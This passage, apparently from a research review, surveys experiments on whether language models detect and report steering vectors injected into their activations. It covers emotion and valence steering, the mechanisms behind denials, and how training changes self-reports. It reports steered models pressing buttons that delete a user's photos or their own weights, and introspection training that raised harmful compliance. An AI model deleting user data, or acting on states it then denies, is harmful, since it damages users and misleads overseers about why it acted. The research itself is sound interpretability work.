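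Qwen2.5-32B didn't name the pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. Without the fine-tuning against denials, all 17,640 of its reports said that nothing had changed, whatever the vector, dose or wording. Because the answer was always the same, these reports are little evidence about pain in particular. The fine-tuned 7B model's reports have the same problem, because fine-tuning replaced one fixed answer with another. When asked about an injected pattern, the model chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including sham trials, where that answer is a false positive.

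Llama showed one small sign of detection. At the highest dose and with the wording about an injected pattern, it reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where it reported none from the text alone. It didn't name pain in those trials, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models detect injected states more often than they identify them.

Information about the injected state was still present in the model's activations just before it answered. Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the last token before the report. It distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. The models can also learn to name the state correctly with training. But the probe is separate from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model without that training uses this information.

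Changing the question didn't help the models identify injected pain, though it did help with some other states. Ferrara tried five more ways of asking and added vectors for joy, anger, calm, the ocean, bread and music. At the higher doses, Llama picked the injected topic over an alternative in 88% to 97% of trials. This doesn't show introspection, because Llama did equally well from the text alone, where its steered answers mentioned the ocean or bread. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for joy, calm, the ocean and music had a small effect on label probabilities that the text doesn't explain. At the highest dose, the vector raised the probability of its own label more than that of any other label in 15% to 55% of tasks, compared with 9% by chance. The pain and sadness vectors never had a reliable effect of this kind.

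### Keeping the steering on

In those trials the vector was off while the model wrote its report, so the question may have come too late. Ferrara repeated the experiment with steering on during both the question and the answer. At about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-32B always reported that nothing had changed, Llama did so 93.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 78.1% of the time. The fine-tuned 7B model named pain in 1.9% of reports, and no other version did.

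At two and a half times that dose, the models often stopped answering the question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it was worthless, alone and a fraud. A second model, which wasn't given the condition, classified the replies that had no usable answer. It classified 69% of the 7B model's replies under the pain vector as expressing sadness and 1.1% as expressing pain.

The sadness wasn't specific to what the steered model said about itself. When it judged a neutral passage by someone else, 77% of its answers also read as sadness. This weakens the impression that the model feels one thing and names another.

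The pain vector might reasonably be called a sadness vector too, since it makes a model call itself worthless. When an unsteered model read the answers that the Qwen models had written under this vector, it called them sad in 19% to 73% of trials, depending on the version.

Fear and sadness left somewhat clearer traces. The table gives some of the high-dose results as the share of replies that named the injected emotion.

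| Model and injected emotion | About itself | About the neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pain | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pain | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fear | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fear | 15.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sadness | 43.9% | 28.3% |

Ferrara made 20 such comparisons for fear and sadness. The models named the emotion significantly more often when describing themselves in six comparisons, and less often in two. The gap for fear in Qwen2.5-7B is large enough to be hard to explain by chance, but the effect appears only in some models and at some doses, and I wouldn't expect it to hold under every change of wording.

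### The deleted photographs

The same vector strongly affects what models do. Tagliabue and colleagues gave fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "guitar" and "piano", told them what each button did, and required them to press one. The table shows how often the 32B model pressed the harmful button.

| Choice | No vector | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
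| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Ferrara got similar results for the photos and the lamp. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials under pain and in 16% to 29% under sadness. Each range covers the versions with and without fine-tuning.

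Controls in *The Pain Axis* contradict the idea that steered models act to relieve pain. The models chose to delete the photos less often when told the button would also relieve their pain (55%, against 75% when not told this). They also pressed a free relief button less often than unsteered models did. An earlier version of the paper, from before these controls, had the subtitle "LLMs represent self-directed harm and act to relieve it". The subtitle now ends "and Act on It".

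The choices may not express a preference. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as its answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. In a version where deleting the photos also promised relief, Ferrara's steered 32B model without fine-tuning chose to delete them in 92.1% of trials when he described that button first, but in only 15.8% when he described it second. Without steering, the model never chose that button, so the vector does change behaviour, but "drawn to the harmful option" describes the change better than "acting on pain".

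The effect also doesn't appear every time the direction is active. Insults from a user activate the direction, but in conversations with such insults, an unsteered model didn't delete the photos in any of 560 choices.

After each choice in the version with promised relief, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning never named pain in the 1,212 trials with the pain vector, including the 373 that followed a harmful choice. The 7B model named pain after 15.2% of its harmful choices when it had only the transcript, which mentions pain in the button descriptions. With the vector added back, the figure fell to 5.8%.

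These are failures to report a state, not misattributions. A model that reports no change hasn't acknowledged a state, so it hasn't credited one to the wrong cause. Finding a misattribution would require asking the model why it pressed that button. It might answer that the user probably had copies of the photos, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students said they liked the box that Tide came in. Neither experiment included this question, so we don't know whether these models would invent a reason or admit that they had none.

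### Two meaningless zones

Cameron Berg, who also worked on the pain study, and Caspar Kaiser tested a broader direction in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). They built a vector for valence (how good or bad a state is) by averaging activations over short passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and subtracting the average for passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness.

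Berg and Kaiser then told a model that it was in an imaginary place, such as Zone N1, and asked it to write a few sentences about its present experience there. The model wrote about each of two zones six times. In their first design, they steered it only when it was in one of the two. With an unpleasant vector, OLMo-2-32B described Zone N1 as "thick with an unexplainable tension", while it described music and laughter in the unsteered Zone W6. The steering had caused the tension, but the model attributed it to the air in the zone. This is the most vivid example of a misplaced state in these experiments, but the prompt had asked for a description of the place, and a vector made from unpleasant passages tends to make a model write more unpleasant passages.

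The model could also read those descriptions when it later chose between the zones, so Berg and Kaiser ran a second design in which it wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. They then fed this fixed text through the model again and added the vector only during the turns about one zone. This changed the model's stored activations without changing any of the words. They switched the steering off before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in.

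Their measure is the choice margin,

m = ln P(steered zone) − ln P(other zone)

which is 0 when the model has no preference and positive when it favours the steered zone. In one example, the steered zone had a crackling fireplace and the scent of vanilla, while the other resembled a laboratory. Not surprisingly, the model already preferred the first, with a margin of 1.78. That corresponds to odds of e^1.78, or about 6 to 1. With pleasant steering in the stored history, the margin was 3.53 and the odds about 34 to 1. If we consider only the two zones, the probability of choosing the cosy one rose from 86% to 97%. The model named it both times, so a reader of the transcript would have seen no effect at all.

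On average, pleasant steering moved the choice towards a zone and unpleasant steering moved it away, and stronger steering had larger effects. This held clearly in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random vectors had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so the vector wasn't just making the model more likely to name a particular zone.

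### Whose state is it?

If the model were acting on a memory of how it had felt, it should matter who visited the zone. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya made the visits, and steered the model while it processed those passages. They divided the effect of this steering on the model's own choice by the effect of steering during the model's own visits. The ratios were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested, where 1 means the visitor makes no difference. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, with no consistent advantage for the model's own visits. When both visitors appeared in one conversation, steering during the model's own visits had a somewhat larger effect.

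Berg and Kaiser also asked the model which zone a man called Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. The steering moved that prediction at least as much as it moved the model's choice for itself. They conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone. Similarly, people who read a glowing restaurant review expect that they and their friends would enjoy the food, no matter who wrote the review.

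The models resemble the men on the swaying bridge, whose fear supposedly became attraction to the interviewer. In both cases, a state from one source changes the value placed on whatever was present at the time. But the men's fear was their own, while the models responded about equally to a state attached to Maya. A change in value also doesn't require a mistaken belief about its cause. Allen and colleagues found that arousal increased attraction even when people were attending to its true source, and the models may likewise prefer a zone without representing a reason for the preference.

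A similar test uses a picture of a person in place of a zone. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adds an emotion vector at the positions where a model processes an image, then asks "How does this person feel?" A model that answers with the injected emotion has attributed it to the person in the picture. However, the question asks only about that person, so the test can't show whether the model would have attributed the emotion to them unprompted.

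Berg and Kaiser didn't ask their models whether they had noticed anything, why they chose a zone, or where the preference came from. Those questions would suit the variant of their experiment in which they replaced the descriptions with empty replies, leaving only the names of the zones in the conversation. Steering still shifted the choice, but a model asked to justify it would have no description to cite. If it gave a reason anyway, it would be confabulating, and if the reason was something about the zone, it would also be misattributing the injected state.

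### Removing a state while denying it

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what it did, and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength unpleasant steering and 21% at half strength. It used the tool on 4% to 5% of turns under pleasant steering and about 7% with random vectors.

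In one reply, the model wrote "As an AI, I do not have personal experiences" and also called the tool that removed the steering. The denial clearly didn't indicate whether the vector was affecting the model's behavior. The tool call doesn't show that the model detected the unpleasant state internally, because it could also have been reacting to its own steered text, and this experiment didn't separate the two.

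Another transcript shows a different kind of error. Under pleasant steering, the model described its processing capabilities as "finely tuned". It identified the source correctly, because the experimenters had told it about the adjustment, but it described a vector made from contentment and relief as a technical improvement. The prompt called the conversation a "technical configuration session", so a model might well have written the same thing without the vector. At best, the transcript illustrates how a model can take a label from its setting.

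### Picking an emotion from a list

Some researchers use self-reports to check that steering has worked. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) instructs the model to "select the ONE emotion that best describes your current emotional state". This check assumes that a steered model will report its state, which Ferrara's results put in doubt.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on the Qwen2.5 family. They steered one layer at a time and checked whether the model gave the injected emotion a higher probability than every other option, from a list of six emotions and "neutral". Anger was the most probable option when injected at 14 to 29 of the 88 layers, depending on the dose. At their best doses, happiness was the most probable at 29 layers and sadness at 19. Fear and disgust never exceeded 7 layers, and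 surprise never exceeded 6.

Even at the best steering strengths, the injected emotion failed to rank first at most layers, though Lin and colleagues present the rising counts as validation of their method. With the weakest steering, anger ranked first at 20 layers while sadness, fear, disgust and surprise ranked first at none, so the models may already have leaned towards answering anger. Lin and colleagues describe no comparison question about someone else's mood. Without one, a correct label could come from the vector pushing the model towards a word, as Ferrara's neutral passage showed for some emotions.

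### A question that changes the answer

A rating from 0 to 9 can pick up smaller differences than a forced choice. Martorell and Bianchi tested how well such ratings track internal states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, then followed each model through 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn they asked the model for a rating, for example of how happy it was, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns.

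The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating would be 7.4.

These ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even where the relationship was positive and significant, the earlier state explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. The state at the moment the model began its answer explained 13.6% in the corresponding cases. Asking the question also changed the state, shifting the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so an abrupt request for a number may be enough to cause the shift, even without any mention of feelings.

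The later probe may partly measure the rating itself, because it reads the same activations the model uses to produce that rating. This would inflate the 13.6%, but it wouldn't make the ratings a better measure of the earlier state.

The ratings depend to some extent on the internal directions, since steering moved them as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings weren't specific. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to each of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself was also nearly as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". A steered model that reports low happiness might therefore be reflecting boredom or a generally gloomy conversation.

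### The effect of delay

Prediction 6 was that a delay between the state and the question would impair source attribution more than it would weaken the state's influence. The zone experiment supports the part about influence. Steering was off by the time the model chose, and more text often came between the steered passages and the choice, but the stored activations still affected the choice.

The prediction is half supported so far, but its more interesting half, about attribution, is untested. Berg and Kaiser didn't ask for a source, and Ferrara's models rarely named the pain even while it was being injected, so a delay could hardly have made their attribution worse. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen detected injections about as often when they stopped steering just before the answer, but that gap is very short.

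Martorell and Bianchi's results also make "no delay" harder to define for a model than for someone stepping off an exercise bike, because even an immediate question adds text after the state, which changes the activations the model answers from. A proper test would start with a state the model can attribute correctly when asked at once, insert different amounts of unrelated text before the question, and measure both the model's choices and the cause it gives for them.

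## How a report is formed inside the model and what training changes

Ferrara's models still carried the injected state when they began to answer, yet they reported no change. Researchers have traced the computation between the injection and the first word of the reply to find out what determines whether a state appears in the answer.

### A "no" that an injection can switch off

The most detailed study is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, usually at layer 37 of 62. The model detected 38% of the injections on average, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected garlic every time and trees almost every time, but never silk, mirrors or irony.

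Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. The researchers left the concept vector in place and replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

Macar and colleagues then used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of MLPs. A transcoder breaks an MLP's output into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Among the features that pushed the answer towards "no", the strongest normally becomes active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". It was most active when there was no injection and became less active as an injection got stronger. They call features like this gates.

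If the gates produce the denial, turning them back on should restore it. The researchers reset the top 200 gates to their normal level during injection trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' quiet state into trials with no injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of them. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect. So the model seems to report an injection mainly because the gates that normally produce its denial are quiet.

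A very large number of features in the layers just after the injection make the gates less active. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections in informal writing. Each has only a tiny effect, so the researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to bring detection down from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting so many features must undo much of what the injection did to the network, so this is weaker evidence for a dedicated mechanism than the result with 200 gates.

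Naming the concept depends much less on the gates than detection does. Resetting the gates cut detection by three quarters, but when the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves and asked only for the topic, it cut correct naming by a fifth, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best when they injected in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the late layers.

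This may explain why the model reports "apple" when the injected concept is bread. Different concepts activate different carriers but suppress mostly the same gates, so a suppressed gate gives little information about which concept suppressed it. The model has to get the concept's name by another route, and if that route provides too little information, it still has to finish its sentence with some word.

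### Is there a single "yes" direction?

A much simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model say yes. Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing the concepts into 242 that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction d, scaled it to length 1, and split every concept vector into two parts:

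v = (v · d) d + r

The first part is the vector's component along d, and r is the remainder. For example, if v = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the component along d is (3, 0) and r is (0, 4). If detection depended only on the component along d, swapping that component between a well-detected and a poorly detected concept would swap their detection rates, and swapping r would have no effect.

| Concepts | Detection, original vector | After exchanging the part along d | After exchanging the rest |
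|---|---|---|---|
| Well detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Poorly detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter, and by similar amounts. The direction d is therefore important, but a push along it explains only part of the result.

The researchers also injected the difference between two concept vectors both ways, as A − B and as B − A. These vectors are exact opposites, so if one pushes the model towards "yes" along a single direction, the other pushes it away, and that direction could not make the model report both. Yet the model reported both for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones.

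The direction d seems to relate more to facts than to agreement. It favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and prompts about science or concrete objects score high on it. This may be why garlic is easier to detect than irony, but it doesn't explain silk. The length of a concept vector barely predicts detection (rank correlation −0.15).

### Deciding whether to report and where

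In September 2026, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by Zou and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved. They used the task with ten candidate words, in which the model picks the one that received an injection or answers "none". They read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so they didn't need another model to grade it. The three models they tested chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injection trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the words.

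The main technique, activation patching, involves running the same prompt with and without an injection, then copying the output of chosen heads from one run to the other. Zou and colleagues trained a selection procedure to find the 32 middle-layer heads that together had the most influence on whether the model reported a position. These gate heads make up 3% to 4% of each model's heads. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a clean run made the model report a position more often, and copying in the other direction made it answer "none" more often. Because the procedure chose the heads for this effect, the stronger evidence is that the effect also appeared with concepts, words and labels the procedure hadn't used.

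One or two router heads in a later layer determine the position. They attend to the token just after the injected word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, that word became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

Zou and colleagues tested how the gate heads and router heads work together by giving them conflicting inputs from two injections. In a clean run, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another word.

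| Model | Chose the gate heads' word | Chose the router heads' word | Chose any one of the others, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

The answer matched the router heads' word. In Llama, the model chose the gate heads' word no more often than a word not used in the patching. But the router heads can't produce a normal report alone. When the router heads carried the location and the gate heads had their clean outputs, the models answered "none" much more often than in an ordinary injection trial. A model can therefore contain usable information about where an injection happened and still answer that there was none.

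The study also helps explain why models miss some concepts. A head's response depends on the size of a change and on how well the change aligns with the direction the head is sensitive to. The main change that gate heads read was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts that the models located well, but the heads picked up 1.20 to 1.80 times as much of it. A head could therefore barely respond to a large change in the wrong direction. Zou and colleagues haven't yet tested this by altering the alignment directly.

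### How the two accounts fit together

The studies agree that a model denies an injection unless something overrides the denial, that the decision to report is partly separate from the details of the report, and that direction matters more than size. The shared word "gate" is confusing, however, because Macar and colleagues' gates block a report when active, while Zou and colleagues' gate heads help produce one when they carry the signal from an injection.

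The studies conflict most obviously over the role of attention. Macar and colleagues found that removing a whole attention layer barely affected detection, and none of the 50 most promising heads helped predict which concepts the model would detect. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou and colleagues inject the vector at one earlier word, and only attention can carry information from there to the position where the answer forms. In Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues follow, the vector is normally present at the answer position too, so an MLP can respond to it there.

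The two sets of parts may well belong to one mechanism, but nobody has tested the same model on both tasks. Zou and colleagues didn't study MLPs, and they worked with models of at most 12 billion parameters. Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace, so some of the features may not correspond exactly to anything the model computes. Both tasks present an injection as the only possible cause, so neither study shows how a model would choose between an injection and the prompt as the cause.

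### Signals that fade before the answer

The logit lens converts the residual stream after a middle layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after injecting "cat" into layers 21 to 42 during the opening exchange. With a short prompt, the injection raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%, a change too small to notice by reading sampled answers.

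With an injection, "yes" began to gain probability at about layer 46 but lost most of that gain in the last two layers. The late start suggests that the vector doesn't favour "yes" directly, and that later layers have to compute something from it first.

In the follow-up, *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the same pattern with nine concepts. The probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then fell sharply. Information about which concept they had injected also peaked there and then declined. They suggest that the drop may occur because training discouraged the model from claiming unusual abilities, because such claims are rare in human writing, or because the model falls back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar, but they haven't tested these explanations.

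The last layers remove the rise in "yes" that follows an injection, but Vogel found that they also remove a weaker rise that starts at about layer 52 when there is no injection. Reading the answer a few layers early would therefore probably give more true reports and more false ones, so the finding doesn't show that the last layers specifically suppress accurate reports. Vogel warns that the logit lens can mislead, since middle layers don't have to store information in the form that the last layer uses.

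Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in two much larger models. In trials where the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. There was no comparable rise for their plain questions. Even after a large increase, "yes" can remain unlikely. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, multiplying them by 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 100.

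The gates in Gemma lie in layers 45 to 61, which is about the right place to cause this fading. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the connection plausible but haven't looked for the same features in Qwen.

A state can also be easy to detect inside a model without becoming the likely answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell Ferrara's injected states apart at the last layer with 99.5% accuracy. An ocean vector made the answer "ocean" about nine times as probable there, partly because the model's earlier text already mentioned the ocean. A pain vector left the probability of "pain" almost unchanged.

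### Learning when to say no

Before a language model is trained to be an assistant, it only predicts text. At that stage, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. To find which stage of training changes this, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage.

After pretraining, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. It still gave many false positives. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. It lowers

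loss = −ln σ(β(g₁ − g₂))

where g₁ is how much training has raised the log probability of the better reply, g₂ is the same for the worse one, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss falls when the gap between the two replies widens. After this stage, false positives were close to zero and the model detected a moderate share of injections.

To check that DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the fine-tuned copy further in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

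| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse shuffled at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with better and worse exchanged | −21.8 points |

A negative figure means the model reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. This may be partly because the grader counts garbled replies as denials.

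The pairs had no obvious connection with introspection. Pairs about mathematics alone gave a gap of 7.8 points, and multilingual pairs alone gave 14.9. After DPO, the model reported the right concept in 7.0% of injection trials, only slightly more than the 4.6% after imitation. The model therefore improved mostly at saying no when it should. Comparing good and bad replies may teach a model what not to claim more directly than imitation can, but Macar and colleagues didn't establish why DPO works.

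In Gemma, the strongest gate shows the described behavior only weakly before this kind of training, which suggests that the default "no" comes largely from training. DPO is probably only part of the explanation in Gemma. When the researchers applied it to the pretrained version, the gap reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the version Google released.

### Making a model readier to report

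Training can also make a model too ready to deny things. Assistants learn to refuse harmful requests, and many of them learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that the two habits were related, so they weakened Gemma's refusal direction. This is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At each layer they computed

h′ = h − w (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

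where r is the refusal direction and w sets how much of it to remove. At injection strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The value of this trade depends on how common injections are. About 90% of the altered model's reports are true if half of all trials contain an injection, but only about 8% are if one trial in 100 does. The model also became more likely to report an injection without getting better at naming the injected concept. It named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%, but the share of detected injections it named correctly fell slightly, from 43% to 38%.

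The effect varied in four other models and was negligible in OLMo at the same strength. Removing a random direction didn't reproduce it. Gemma's strongest gate still responded to injections as usual, so refusal seems to add to the gates' suppression of reports.

Macar and colleagues also used about 1,000 preference pairs to train five models to say that something in them plays the role of a feeling, instead of denying it. All five then detected more injections at strength 2, with false positives still near zero. Training them to sound emotional raised false positives as well as detections, and training them to hedge had no effect. The claims the models learned to make about themselves therefore mattered more than their tone.

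Refusal may not explain why models fail to report pain, though. Ferrara found little similarity between the pain direction and a rough estimate of the refusal direction (cosine similarity of at most 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen). He didn't test whether removing refusal would make these models report pain.

The largest improvement came from a single trained vector, which Macar and colleagues added to one of Gemma's layers in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model name an injected concept and deny an injection when there was none. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and there were still no false positives. The share of trials in which the model both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

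One constant vector can't contain the names of 100 concepts that were not in its training data, so the information must already have been in the model and the vector must have made it easier to report. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary detection rates underestimate what a model could report about an injection.

### Training a model to detect steering

Rivera and Africa trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, for seven open models using 500 concepts. They injected a concept vector in three quarters of the training examples, and in a third of those the prompt suggested a different concept. In the remaining examples, they injected either random noise or nothing. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

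| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Right name after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models gave a false positive when there was no injection. Gemma also dismissed random noise of the same size in 94% of trials. Gemma's accuracy fell to 70% when an earlier passage primed a different concept from the injected one. Rivera and Africa say that the text misled the model, but they list no wrong concept names in these trials, so most of the failures may have been missed injections.

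After training, Gemma rarely detected vectors that were very different from those used in training. Rivera and Africa built new vectors by other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the training kind. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of vectors with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, 64% at 0.7, and at most 9% below 0.3. They conclude that it had learned to recognise certain directions, not anomalies in general. That is probably right, but less similar vectors may also represent the concept less well, which would leave less to detect.

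Their theory explains why direction matters. If the residual stream varies from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped way, the best possible detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where α is the strength of the injection and Σ describes how much the stream normally varies in each direction. Suppose v has length 1 and α is 2. In a direction where the stream usually varies by 1, the ratio is 2. In a direction where it varies by 5, the ratio is only 0.4, and the same injection is lost in ordinary variation. The theory also predicts a threshold, and detection in Gemma did rise steeply, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

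In the trained Gemma, successive layers gradually turned the effects of different concept vectors towards a common direction. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last. No small group of attention heads was necessary, unlike in the models that Zou and colleagues studied. When Rivera and Africa predicted a concept vector's effect at the last layer and added that effect there directly, the model was as likely to report an injection as after a normal one. Adding the original vector at the last layer didn't work. A similar transformation already exists in the untrained model, so training seems to have put it to a new use.

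The training lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although reducing the adapter's strength by a tenth brought the score back up to 33.2% without reducing detection. After training, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even without steering.

Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers more often than the untrained ones. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because untrained models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. People can sometimes correct for arousal once they know where it came from, but these models hadn't learned to correct for the influence they reported.

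### When the state is not on the list

Ferrara trained an adapter to report injected emotions. The text was the same in every condition, so the right answer could come only from the internal state. The adapter was right every time on tasks it hadn't seen, while the same models without it never named an emotion.

He then trained adapters on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction, and tested them on sadness, anger, calm, music and another random direction. With the wording used in training, Qwen2.5-7B still named every trained state correctly but was right about the new ones in only 0% to 6% of trials. It called sadness pain, the closest trained direction, in every trial, and called anger fear, also the closest, in 70%. It reported calm as nothing.

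These are the clearest examples of a model detecting a real state but misnaming it. The mistakes are also more systematic than the answer "apple", since the wrong name often belongs to a similar state.

But the test may have understated the adapter's ability. During training, "sadness" was a possible answer but never the correct one, so the model may have learned to avoid the word. When Ferrara changed the question to ask how the model felt, Qwen named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%. Llama named none of the new states with either wording.

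Rivera and Africa's models could name concepts they hadn't been trained on, probably in part because their training covered 500 others. With that many, learning a general way to turn a vector into a word is easier than memorising each pair, whereas a model trained on six can just memorise them. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the number of concepts mattered.

### Self-knowledge or a learned classifier?

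One could object that all of these trained models contain only a classifier for vectors. In one sense this is true, since any system that detects injections has to sort states into two groups. Its reports can still be accurate and depend on the internal state directly rather than through the text, which satisfies three of Lindsey's four conditions. It is less clear whether the models have learned anything about themselves beyond the task they practised.

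Singh and colleagues show how easily a task can be mistaken for a test of self-knowledge. In one common test, researchers label sentences according to a model's own activations, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new sentences. A simple classifier that saw only the input to the first layer did at least as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded by learning about the sentences rather than by using their own activations. In injection experiments the sentences stay the same, so models can't use this particular shortcut.

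How much the training added is a better guide to whether the model already had the ability. Removing refusal teaches the model nothing about injections, and adding one constant vector can teach it very little, so the large gains from both suggest that the ability was already there. Ferrara's adapter looks much more like a classifier for six states. Rivera and Africa's models fall in between, since they can name new concepts but only detect vectors similar to those in their training.

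None of this training teaches a model to identify the source of a state. Rivera and Africa's examples don't include a prompt that produces the same state as an injection, and the correct answer for every concept vector is that someone injected it. A trained model might therefore also report an injection when a long passage about rivers has activated that concept. Testing it with Singh and colleagues' "obsessed" prompt would show whether training reduces misattribution or only makes models more likely to report an injection.

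Prediction 7 was that practice would help, but mostly with states like those practised. The evidence supports this well if "like" means similar in vector direction rather than in topic. A model trained on hundreds of concepts can detect a new one, but it may miss a familiar concept if the vector is built differently. Reports about a model's ordinary activity have a similar limit. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that what models learned about reporting signals such as a neuron's activity carried over to new positions in the text, but not to new neurons or layers. The prediction missed how much weakening a model's habit of refusing can improve its reports, even without practice.
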